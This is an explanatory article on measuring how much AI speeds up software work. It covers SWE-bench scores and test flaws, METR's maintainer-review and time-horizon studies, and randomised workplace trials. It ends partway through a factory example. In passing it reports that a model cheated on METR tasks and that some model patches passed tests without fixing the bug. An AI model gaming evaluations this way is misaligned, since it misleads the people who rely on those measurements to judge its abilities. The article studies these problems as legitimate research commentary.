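# Measuring how much AI speeds up software work: randomised workplace experiments and benchmark scores

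## Benchmark scores, workplace experiments and the meaning of uplift

Researchers measure how good artificial intelligence (AI) is at software work in two main ways. A benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks with a fixed grader, usually a batch of automatic tests, and the score is the share of tasks that an AI system completes correctly. A field experiment is a randomised trial on people doing their real work in their normal setting. Economists have long used such trials to study new technologies. They give the tool to a random selection of workers, or allow it on a random selection of tasks, and compare the outcomes with those of the rest.

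In 2025, a careful experiment on how much AI speeds up software work pointed in the opposite direction from benchmark scores, which cast doubt on using scores to estimate the speedup. People are tempted to rely on scores because they are easy to produce and AI companies publish them with most new models. Field experiments take months, cover few people, and often report on tools that developers have already replaced.

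### From issue to release

Most software is kept in a repository, a shared collection of code with a record of every change. Work on it usually starts with an issue, a short note describing a bug to fix or a feature to add. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) give an example from pandas, a Python library for data analysis, in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. The issue reported that a function for computing correlations was returning values well above 1, the maximum possible correlation. A contributor wrote a fix that forced the results to stay between −1 and 1, and submitted it as a pull request, a proposed change to the codebase.

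Next, another developer, often a maintainer (a person who decides which changes a project accepts), reviews and tests the code, checking its correctness, speed and fit with the project's style. In the pandas case, the reviewer wanted to know whether other functions needed the same fix. Once the contributor has dealt with the comments, someone merges the change into the main code and the issue closes. Users get the fix later, when the project publishes its next release. Review practices vary widely, from checking every line to merging without looking.

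Writing code is only one of these stages. A tool that speeds it up can leave the other stages unchanged or add work to them.

### How SWE-bench turns a past issue into a test

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench*, the benchmark at the centre of this debate, by filtering about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular open-source Python projects. They kept the merged pull requests that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran those tests with and without each fix, and discarded every case in which no test went from failing to passing. That left 2,294 tasks.

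For each item, a model receives the text of the issue and the codebase as it stood before the fix, and must produce a patch (a set of edits to the code). The grader applies the patch and runs two groups of tests that the model has not seen. The fail-to-pass tests failed on the old code and passed after the human fix, so they check whether the patch solves the problem. The pass-to-pass tests passed both before and after the human fix, so they check whether the patch has broken anything else. A patch gets credit only if it passes every test in both groups.

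One SWE-bench item comes from SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, whose function kernS crashed on the input "(2*x)/(x-1)". The issue text gives that input and the error message. The hidden test runs kernS on the same input and checks that it returns the right expression. OpenAI uses this as an example of a good item in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). Many other items had vague issue texts or tests that would reject a valid fix. OpenAI therefore had 93 software developers screen 1,699 of the items, with three developers per item, and discarded any item in which at least one of the three saw a serious flaw. From the remaining items it built SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 that most later scores refer to.

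Those scores rose quickly. The best model in the original 2023 paper, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the full set. In August 2024 OpenAI measured GPT-4o at 33.2% on Verified. Anthropic then reported 49% for an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at a time when no model had passed 50%. Each score reflects both a model and its scaffold, the surrounding software that feeds the model prompts, runs its commands and returns the results. Together they make up a coding agent, a system that reads a codebase, edits files and runs commands over many steps with little human input. The scaffold affects scores a good deal. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, cite 62.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 70.2% for the same model with a custom scaffold.

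In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* called the benchmark increasingly contaminated, meaning that models had seen the items or their solutions in training, and recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes the successor's public set as 731 harder tasks in four programming languages. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, which documents how the research group runs the test, now carries the label "Flawed". SWE-bench Verified still matters here because it produced the scores that conflicted with the experimental evidence.

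### Randomised trials and uplift

Suppose a developer with forty bugs to fix runs a randomised trial by tossing a coin for each bug, before starting on any of them, to decide whether AI is allowed. The bugs with AI allowed take 90 minutes on average, and the others take 120. Because the coin alone determined the groups, they should be about equally hard, apart from chance differences, which tend to shrink as the number of bugs grows. The 120 minutes is therefore a fair estimate of how long the first group would have taken without AI. If the developer had chosen when to use AI, they might have used it on the easy bugs, and the comparison would have mixed up the effect of the tool with the difficulty of the work.

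Uplift is the factor or percentage by which access to AI changes what a worker achieves, compared with the same worker without it. Nobody can observe both halves of that comparison for a single bug, since a developer who has fixed it once cannot come to it fresh. Random assignment gets around the problem by estimating an average over many bugs. Becker and colleagues, who tossed a simulated coin for nearly every task in their trial, define the effect as

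S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI disallowed) − 1

In the example, S is 90/120 − 1, or −25%. This also means that the developer fixes a third more bugs per hour (120/90 = 1.33). Both numbers describe the same speedup, so readers can easily mistake one study's "25%" and another's "33%" for different results.

A benchmark score does not compare how long work takes with and without AI. Two agents could get the same score by each solving half of a set of bugs, even if one solved the half that would have taken a developer five minutes per bug and the other solved the half that would have taken a day per bug. The second agent could be worth far more to the developer.

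### From a score to a gain in productivity

METR (2026), a research nonprofit that evaluates AI capabilities and risks, estimates that the best models in early 2025 could resolve 40 to 52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified on their own. The higher scores for Claude 3.7 Sonnet suggest that this range may be too low. Yet METR's trial from February to June 2025, by Becker and colleagues, found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI. The developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, so a difference in models does not explain the gap between the benchmark and trial results. The slowdown is more surprising because developers could choose not to use AI when they expected it not to help.

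The two findings clash only if a high score ought to mean a gain in productivity. Spelled out, that inference needs five premises:

1. Benchmark tasks resemble the tasks that developers really do.
2. Work that passes the grader is work that a project would accept.
3. What a model does alone predicts what a person achieves with it.
4. Time saved on tasks becomes value produced.
5. More from each developer becomes more delivered software.

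The Verified items resemble workplace tasks only partly at best. Brand and Denain report that human annotators judged that 39% of the items would take an experienced engineer who knows the codebase under 15 minutes to fix, and that another 52% would take between 15 minutes and an hour. About 87% are bug fixes, and nearly half come from the web framework Django. The selection method explains much of this, because a pull request that closes one issue and includes its own test is likely to be small and self-contained, and human screeners then removed unclear items. Working developers also design features, restructure old code and interpret vague requests.

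Still, the trial's tasks were not necessarily too hard for AI. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two of the trial's repositories, and its code passed the human-written tests 38% of the time. This is not far below the benchmark range, though with so few issues the margin of error is about 19 percentage points either way.

A patch that passes its tests can still be rejected, because reviewers also care about documentation, style and whether the next developer can build on the code. METR estimated that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI patches that pass SWE-bench Verified's tests.

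Suppose that both of these premises held perfectly. The step from a model alone to a person with a model could still fail, and a little arithmetic shows how. Say a task takes a developer T minutes unaided. The developer first hands it to an agent that succeeds with probability p, spends c minutes on instructions, waiting and checking, and does the task by hand if the agent fails. The expected time is

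c + (1 − p)T

Reading a 50% score as a halving of the work assumes that the overhead, c, is zero. The developer saves time only if c is less than pT, the success rate multiplied by the time the task takes without AI. For a one-hour task with p at 0.5, the break-even point is 30 minutes of overhead. A 19% slowdown would take about 41 minutes of overhead at that success rate, but only 17 minutes if one patch in ten is good enough to use. This is a toy model, since real developers don't delegate everything and they repair half-good patches instead of discarding them. Still, it shows that a low rate of acceptable work and a moderate amount of checking time can together produce a slowdown that neither would produce alone.

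In *Why Agent Hype can fall short of reality* (2025), Joel Becker, the trial's first author, makes the same comparison in words, weighing the whole assisted workflow, including instruction, review and repair, against what the developer would otherwise have done. Becker conjectures that a tool might have to be right 95 to 99% of the time before developers could accept its output without much checking, though the trial did not measure this. Becker also describes extra work that the formula leaves out. If an agent does task A, and task B depends on knowing how A was done, the developer has to reconstruct that knowledge before starting B, so doing both by hand may be faster. This most affects developers who know their code very well, since they start with the most context and need the least help.

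A low benchmark score does not rule out uplift, just as a high one does not guarantee it. A model that finishes almost no tasks alone may still save people time by completing lines of code or finding the right file. In its instructions to participants, METR said that even very weak models can give people some speedup, and that very strong ones may still be some way from replacing them.

The last two premises concern what happens after a task is done. Suppose a developer uses AI to write a chart-drawing script in ten minutes that would have taken two hours by hand. If the script was worth two hours of work, the developer has gained an hour and fifty minutes. If nobody would have written it without AI, the gain is only the script's value less ten minutes, which may be very little. The gain also depends on the rest of the organisation. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton,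 2026) followed 718 firms as they adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding productivity rose, but software output did not rise to match. With coding agents, the obstacle was review, which took longer, and a larger share of changes were sent back for revision.

Neither of these later losses can explain the 2025 slowdown. Becker and colleagues measured hours per task and fixed the list of tasks before randomisation, so the value of the tasks and the queue for release could not affect the result. If the slowdown is real, the explanation has to lie in the first three premises. Equally, a trial could find large savings on every task at a firm that ships hardly any more software.

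### Why forecasters care

AI research is largely software work. METR told its participants that it wanted to know when models might greatly speed up AI research and development, because that could create a feedback loop in which better AI produces better AI sooner. Benchmark scores already inform such judgements. OpenAI introduced SWE-bench Verified as one of the measures of model autonomy in its Preparedness Framework, the company's system for tracking catastrophic risks. A forecaster who converts such scores directly into research speed is relying on all five premises. If they fail in the way the 2025 trial suggests, the forecast will predict acceleration too early. If models can greatly help researchers with work they can't yet finish alone, acceleration could be under way before it is visible in the scores.

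The tools have also advanced since that trial. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) describes how, by late 2026, coding agents were submitting pull requests on their own across large repositories. Awan compared 669 developers before and after agents arrived in their projects and found no sign that the developers put in less effort; they wrote longer descriptions of their changes and tested somewhat more. Measuring the uplift from these agents has become harder because, as METR (2026) reported in February, a growing number of developers decline to join a trial that would make them work without AI.

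## What a coding benchmark score says about accepted work

In a study published in March 2026, METR directly checked whether a benchmark score reflects usable work by showing graded patches to the people who decide what a project accepts. It recruited four active maintainers from three of the 12 projects behind SWE-bench Verified: two from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one from Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one from pytest (a testing tool). Issues from these three projects make up 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

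### What maintainers would merge

The maintainers reviewed 296 pull requests written by five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR did not tell them who or what had written each one. They accepted the change or requested revisions much as they would at work, except that they could not run the project's automatic checks, because METR had restored each codebase to its state at the time of the issue. METR also told them to overlook missing tests, since nobody had asked the models to write any, which made the review more lenient on the AI patches. The main analysis counts any patch that failed the benchmark's own tests as rejected.

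Reviewers are inconsistent, so a raw acceptance rate reflects the strictness of the reviewer as well as the quality of the patch. To measure the strictness, METR mixed in 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged at the time. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR took that as the practical maximum and divided every model's acceptance rate by it:

adjusted rate = raw acceptance rate ÷ 0.68

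Dividing a model's raw rate of 34% by 0.68 gives an adjusted rate of 50%. The test-based scores need no correction, since every human patch passes the tests. The adjustment assumes that reviewers are as inconsistent about AI patches as about human ones. Most of the disagreement over the human patches seems to have been about finishing touches, since maintainers rated around 85% of human patches as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable.

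After the adjustment, test-based scores were on average 24.2 percentage points higher than acceptance rates, with a standard error of 2.7. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. METR used the adjusted gap to estimate that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests. METR also tried a more lenient standard, counting a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% finished, and scores still fell by about half.

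The reviewers also gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches had poor code quality, such as wordy code or code that ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere in the project, or passed the tests without fixing the issue. The mix of reasons varied by model. Reviewers accepted many more patches from Claude 3.7 Sonnet than from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its patches also passed the tests without solving the problem. Acceptance rose little with Claude 4 Opus, though many patches that would once have failed the tests now fell short only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality, where GPT-5 was clearly weaker than the Anthropic models. These faults take very different amounts of a developer's time. A style problem may take a few minutes to fix, while a patch that passes its tests but leaves the bug in place can do harm until somebody notices.

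METR also estimated that test scores were rising 9.6 points a year faster than acceptance rates, but the estimate is too uncertain to show that benchmark progress is outpacing real progress. The standard error is 5.5, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 20 and includes zero. The estimate also comes from a line fitted to just five models, and it changes a great deal with the choice of models and projects. The table gives the figures in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.

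| Sample | Average gap between test score and acceptance | How much faster test scores rose, per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All five models, all three projects | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |
| Only models that led the field at release | 20.6 (3.0) | 4.1 (12.1) |
| scikit-learn | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |
| pytest | 43.1 (5.2) | 23.7 (10.5) |

The gap between test scores and acceptance appears in every row. The difference in their growth reverses for scikit-learn, where acceptance rose faster than test scores. The study therefore gives forecasters good reason to discount the level of a score but little reason to discount its growth.

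Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would normally revise a patch after the first review. METR therefore does not claim that the models were incapable of acceptable work, and it expects that better prompting would remove many of the faults. It used a single scaffold, and some maintainers may have recognised the old human patches. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025, so the "roughly half" figure describes unrevised first drafts by models now more than a year old.

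### Larger changes

The human fixes in that study changed about 17 lines of code on average. An earlier METR comparison, from August 2025, used much larger jobs, with human fixes averaging more than 500 lines. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from the repositories of the 2025 trial and passed the human-written tests 38% of the time. METR's staff read 15 of the agent's pull requests and judged that none could be merged without changes.

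Only four of the 15 passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had faulty documentation, three had formatting or typing problems, and one had an error in its core function that the human-written tests had missed. Both repositories are large and mature, with stricter standards than many software projects. The reviewers were not the projects' maintainers, a weakness that the 2026 study corrected.

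The staff then estimated how long a person would need to bring each patch up to standard. The estimates averaged 26 minutes for patches that had passed the tests and 42 minutes for all 15 patches. The original maintainers had taken about 78 minutes per task. By these figures, a developer could save time with an agent even if none of its patches were mergeable, as long as the overhead was under 36 minutes per task. Rejected patches alone therefore do not explain the slowdown in the 2025 trial. Either the overhead was also large or the repair estimates are too low. The estimates are quite possibly too low, since METR calls them very rough and its staff had the finished human fix in front of them when making them.

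### Good patches that fail, and answers the models remember

Tests can also reject valid work. For its February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had at least six experienced engineers examine each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks.

The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that a solution could pass only if it was written in one particular way. In a task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function called get_annotation. That name isn't in the issue, so a correct fix that uses a different name fails immediately. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that weren't in the issue. One SymPy pull request fixed three separate problems with a function for finding modular roots. The benchmark's task describes only one of them,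 but its tests cover all three.

The flawed tasks come to about 82, or 16% of the whole benchmark, well above the 5 to 10% that Brand and Denain estimated in 2025. This implies that a model with no inside knowledge would struggle to score much above 84%. The leading score at the time of the audit was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months before.

OpenAI's count also raises doubts about METR's decision to treat every failed test as a rejection. METR had checked that decision by showing maintainers 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue. The sample was small and not random, and it came from three projects, while the two flawed tasks described above came from others. If flawed tests are as common in those three projects as in the rest of the benchmark, true acceptance rates would be somewhat higher than METR reported.

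A model can pass an unfair test if its training data included the answer. SWE-bench draws on public code, which AI companies also use for training. To check for this, OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt three other models about each task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5.2 reproduced a fix to Django from a fragment of the issue text. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a comment from the code around another fix word for word. Gemini 3 Flash produced details of the issue and the fix, including line numbers, from just a task's identification number.

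Bad tests increase the effect of memorisation on a benchmark score, because a test that rejects a valid new solution will still accept the original one if the model remembers it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter named edit_only, which the issue does not clearly specify, and the model's reasoning stated that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1. As models approach the top score on such a benchmark, recall accounts for more of each additional point.

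The best score on the public tasks of SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI's suggested replacement, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In a second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI used AI agents and a researcher to check the tasks, and separately had five engineers review each suspicious one. The agent-led review marked 200 tasks as broken and the engineers marked 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

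Some of these flaws lower scores, such as strict tests and missing or misleading instructions. Others raise them, such as "low-coverage tests", which let incomplete fixes pass and were the engineers' most common choice of flaw for 9.4% of the tasks. A model that solved every sound task and no broken one would score about 70%. A model that scored 80.3% must therefore have passed broken tasks amounting to at least a tenth of the benchmark, whether through weak tests, good guesses or memory. Memory probably contributed less than the other two, because OpenAI had found contamination to be rarer and milder than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory.

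### Tasks that come with everything needed to do them

Even with better tests, benchmark tasks may not resemble the work developers do. An automatic grader needs a task with a checkable answer, and a fair benchmark must give the model all the information it needs. Much of the work in a real project meets neither condition. A developer may need to know why an odd-looking function exists, which customers rely on a bug, or what the team tried last year and abandoned, and often nobody has written this down. Lee (2026) adds in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that workplace tasks depend on other tasks and people, that goals shift along the way, and that colleagues may disagree afterwards about whether the job was done well.

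There is some evidence of how much time this background knowledge saves. METR's staff were 5 to 18 times faster than outside engineers at resolving issues from METR's own codebase, according to Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, which takes the result from the appendix of a METR paper. Four fixes from SWE-bench Verified show a similar pattern. The benchmark's annotators had rated each at under 15 minutes for someone who knew the code, but when METR had engineers attempt them, they took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Brand and Denain, who report these times, note that nobody recorded how well those engineers knew the projects.

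An agent that opens a repository for the first time is in much the same position as the outsider. But the developer deciding whether to use the agent is usually an insider, so the agent has to be faster than the insider to be worth using.

### The time horizon

METR's best-known measure expresses AI ability in units of human time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, timed on human experts, at which the model should succeed half the time. METR first pays people to do the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs the model on every task several times and fits a curve in which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. In its simplest form the curve is

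P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time, h is the horizon and β sets how steeply success falls off. When t equals h, the probability is one half. The length of task at which the model succeeds 80% of the time is always shorter, and with β equal to 1 it is a quarter of h.

The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can work or how long it takes. Success also varies between tasks of similar length, rather than being an even chance on each. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on around a third of tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

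The human times come from skilled contractors with about five years' experience on average, who get the same instructions as the agent and have little or no prior knowledge of the task. METR compares them to new hires or freelancers and warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean a model can do eight hours of an established employee's work. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and all have answers that a program can check.

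How success is judged makes a large difference to the result. When METR calculated horizons from its SWE-bench data, Claude Sonnet 4.5's was about 50 minutes when automatic tests judged success and about 8 minutes when the maintainers did. Both figures are imprecise because most SWE-bench tasks are of similar length and the curve has to extend beyond them.

To place an upper limit on a model's ability, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and by 2026 it had few left. Lee cites a horizon of 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, but the confidence interval for the latter runs from 5 to 66 hours. The human times were also uncertain for tasks that long. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that it had measured them for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the others. Its choice of statistical model also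 mattered more. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one mistake had cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with less effect on older ones.

In June 2026, METR could not settle on a time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model had cheated on some tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* puts the horizon at about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR leaves out the runs with cheating, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success.

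In November, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an updated analysis with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. In METR's original data, from March 2025, the doubling time was about seven months.

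### Critics of the time horizon

Witkin argues that we can learn almost nothing from the original graph, chiefly because of problems with the human completion times. Each task had only about three successful attempts, mostly by people from METR's professional network. METR paid them by the hour, which rewarded slow work despite bonuses for speed. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, participants spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Perhaps a third of the tasks in the main set had solutions on the public internet.

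A common reply is that such errors shift the whole graph up or down without changing its slope. Witkin answers that the errors may not be the same size for every task. If specialists would do the long tasks much faster than METR's contractors but the short ones only a little faster, the true growth would be slower than the graph shows.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested part of this argument by carrying the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. The horizons were much less certain, and a consistent error as large as the typical difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 up or down. Some errors make the horizons too short. METR averages only the successful human attempts, and accounting for the failures raises the horizons by 28 to 47%. The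 analysis could not rule out that METR had assigned stronger contractors to harder tasks, which would affect the doubling time. Still, Witkin's conclusion looks too sweeping, because the growth rate is fairly well supported for tasks of this kind, even though the horizon lengths are not.

Even a steady growth rate may not mean steady progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely rose between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, perhaps because much of the human time on short tasks goes on reading instructions. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

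The charge that the tasks are unrealistic is harder to answer. METR itself scored its original tasks for "messiness", meaning features of real work such as scarce resources, changing conditions and mistakes that cannot be undone. Witkin points out that no model in the original paper succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half. Models have become much better since, but the November 2026 update found a similar weakness. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

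### From a model alone to a person with a model

An agent's success rate can overstate its value to a developer who knows the code. An agent with a one-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that would take an outsider an hour. If the developer works 5 to 18 times faster than an outsider, the same task takes 3 to 12 minutes by hand. Using the agent then saves time on average only if instructing it and checking its work takes less than half as long as doing the task by hand, which is six minutes at most.

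This calculation probably exaggerates the problem for many projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour, and the 18 issues in METR's earlier comparison had taken their own maintainers 1.3 hours on average. If outsiders were also 5 to 18 times slower than maintainers on those issues, the issues would have been 6- to 23-hour jobs on METR's scale and the agent should almost never have succeeded, but it passed the tests 38% of the time. The two repositories are unusually well documented and their developers discuss everything in public, so outsiders may be slowed less there than in METR's own codebase.

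Solo scores can also understate an agent's usefulness, because a person can correct its misunderstandings early, ask for a second draft or choose what to delegate. Suppose a developer has three two-hour tasks, and the agent is reliable on one, hopeless on another and erratic on the third. GPT-5's reliability varied in this way across tasks of about this length. With the same agent, and so the same benchmark score, a developer who can tell the tasks apart hands over only the first and saves most of two hours, while one who can't may hand over all three and lose much of the time saved to checking failures.

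Companies that build AI have begun to measure how often agents succeed at tasks their own staff delegate. OpenAI published such results in *Research acceleration* (November 2026). Its agents completed 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Success rates varied widely by kind of work. Agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed on 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). Researchers who know this can get more out of the agents than the average suggests. But because researchers choose what to delegate, the rates do not describe research work as a whole.

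The results are far below what time horizons would suggest. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates of the length of task at which models succeed 80% of the time. The benchmark-based estimate was 33 times as long as the one from OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as the one from Google's. Naam had no METR measurements for these models and extrapolated them from a general index of AI ability, so the exact ratios are doubtful. Some of the delegated tasks may also have been impossible for anyone. But those problems alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap, and it fits what happened when maintainers judged SWE-bench patches instead of automatic tests.

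### Which scores are still informative

SWE-bench Verified remains useful for comparing older or weaker models. A score near its ceiling is good evidence that a model can fix small, clearly described bugs in well-known Python projects, though some of the fixes may come from memory. The benchmark can no longer separate the leading models. SWE-bench Pro is only a little better at this, because its top score is already above 80% and about 30% of its tasks are broken.

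The time horizon is still the best of these measures for tracking change over several years, because METR can add longer tasks as models improve. Its growth rate is more reliable than any single figure in hours. On tasks that call for judgement, models have plenty of room to improve in the new evaluations in METR's November update, but Newsroom America quotes the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor as saying that much more evaluation work of this kind is needed.

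## What random assignment in a workplace establishes

The easiest way to estimate uplift, comparing developers who have taken up AI with those who haven't, is unreliable because early adopters may be better programmers to begin with, be keener, or have work that suits the tool.

Economists describe the problem in terms of potential outcomes. For any given month, each worker has two: Y(1), what they would produce with the tool, and Y(0), what they would produce without it. The tool's effect on that worker is Y(1) − Y(0), but the month reveals only one of the two. Suppose that keen adopters would merge 12 pull requests a month without AI, that everyone else would merge 9, and that the tool adds one a month for anybody who uses it. The adopters then merge 13 and the rest still merge 9. The difference has two parts:

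users' output − non-users' output = effect on the users + difference in Y(0)

13 − 9 = 1 + 3

Suppose developers who choose to use an AI tool average 13 pull requests and those who don't average 9, but the adopters would have averaged 12 without the tool. Three of the four extra pull requests are then due to selection bias. A manager comparing the two groups would see a 44% gain, although the tool increased the adopters' output by only 8%.

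If a lottery decides who gets the tool, the average outcome without the tool, Y(0), is the same in both groups apart from chance, so the selection-bias term drops out. Without a lottery, researchers can adjust only for recorded traits, such as experience or past output, and employers rarely record enthusiasm for AI.

### Home working at Ctrip

*Does Working from Home Work?* (Bloom, Liang and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment at Ctrip, a Chinese travel agency that wanted to know whether its call-centre workers would slack off at home. Ctrip first assigned staff by lottery, then later let the same staff choose where to work. It began by asking nearly 1,000 workers in Shanghai whether they wanted to try working from home. Of the 503 who volunteered, 249 had the required six months' service, broadband and private room. The chairman publicly drew a ball from an urn to decide which group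 would work from home. Staff with even-numbered birthdays were selected and did so four days a week for nine months, while the others stayed in the office. Both groups had the same equipment, pay system and queue of calls.

The home workers answered 13% more calls, mostly because they spent about 9% more minutes on the phone, with shorter breaks and fewer sick days. They handled only 3 to 4% more calls per minute. Any trial that measures weekly output without measuring hours, including a trial of AI, can't show whether people worked faster or longer.

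After the nine-month experiment, Ctrip let everyone choose where to work. About half of the home workers went back to the office, especially those who had done relatively badly at home, and the performance gain from home working rose to 22%. The gain rose because the people still working from home were the ones it suited, not because home working had become better for any given person. A study of developers who have chosen to keep using AI would reflect the same self-selection, so it would poorly predict the effect of a company giving the tool to everyone.

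### The effect of an offer and the effect of use

Employers can choose who is offered a tool, but often can't control whether those people use it. Researchers therefore estimate the intention-to-treat effect by comparing everyone offered the tool with everyone not offered it, regardless of who used it. Dropping the people who ignored the offer would bring back the selection bias that random assignment had removed.

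Suppose a company offers an AI tool to a random half of its developers. Forty per cent of those offered the tool use it, and 10% of the others get it some other way. Output is 3% higher in the group with the offer, so the intention-to-treat effect is 3%. To find the effect of using the tool, we can sort the developers by how they would respond to an offer. Ten per cent would use the tool regardless, since that many use it without an offer. Sixty per cent would not use it even if offered. The remaining 30% are the compliers, who use it only if offered it.

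The lottery puts the same mix of people in each group. Those who would use the tool regardless are using it in both groups, and those who would never use it are using it in neither, so they contribute nothing to the difference in output. The whole 3% has to come from the compliers:

0.30 × complier effect = 3%

complier effect = 3% / (0.40 − 0.10) = 10%

Researchers can't identify individual compliers, because a developer who was offered the tool and used it might have used it without the offer.

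The calculation depends on several assumptions besides the lottery, and workplaces can break all of them:

- The offer affects output only through use of the tool. If it comes with a training course that improves everyone's habits, and the course accounts for one of the three points, the complier effect is 2/0.30, or about 7%.
- The offer puts nobody off. A developer who would happily use AI on a private account, but avoids the company's monitored version, violates this.
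- The offer changes use by a good margin. If use were 12% in one group and 10% in the other, the formula would divide by 0.02, and a chance difference of half a per cent in output would turn into an effect of 25%.
- One person's offer leaves other people's output alone. Colleagues who share code and review each other's work make this doubtful.

The percentages are also accurate only if compliers normally produce about as much as the average developer. If they produced twice as much, the same extra output would be a gain of only 5%.

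A manager deciding whether to buy licences mostly needs the intention-to-treat effect, because some licences will go unused. The complier effect is closer to what a forecaster wants, but it measures the effect only on people who use the tool because they were offered it at that moment. It leaves out those who refused, who may be using the tool two years later.

### Microsoft 365 Copilot and the definition of a user

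Workers use a tool to varying degrees, and the complier effect depends heavily on how much use researchers require before they count someone as a user. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) covers 7,137 office workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. A random half received Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Microsoft's email, meeting and document programs. Microsoft employed three of the four researchers, and its marketing team recruited the firms.

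Before the trial, the average worker spent 11.7 hours a week on email. The offer of a Copilot licence cut this by an average of 1.3 hours. Dillon and colleagues also estimated the complier effect, which is the effect on workers who used Copilot regularly because they were offered a licence. They defined regular use as opening Copilot in at least half of the weeks. These workers saved 3.6 hours a week, or 31%. The ratio of the 1.3-hour saving to the 3.6-hour saving implies that the offer raised the share of regular users by about 36 percentage points.

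However, the 3.6-hour estimate depends on how use is defined, unlike the 1.3-hour estimate. More than 90% of the workers with licences used Copilot at least once, so if a single use were enough to count, the complier effect would be little more than 1.3 hours. The stricter definition credits regular users with any time that occasional users saved, so 3.6 hours is probably too high for regular users.

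The main change was also in email. Time in meetings stayed the same, although people used Copilot most in meetings, and the number of documents workers completed did not clearly increase. The software logs recorded activity in Microsoft's programs but not the content of the work, so the trial cannot show what people did with any time they saved.

### A cutting die that factory workers resisted

A useful tool can have an intention-to-treat effect close to zero. Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues (2014), in *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, worked with football makers in Sialkot, Pakistan, where 135 firms use metal dies to stamp hexagons and pentagons out of sheets of artificial leather. The researchers invented a die that fits more pentagons onto each sheet. They conservatively estimated that it reduced total costs by about 1%, in an industry where profit margins average 8%.

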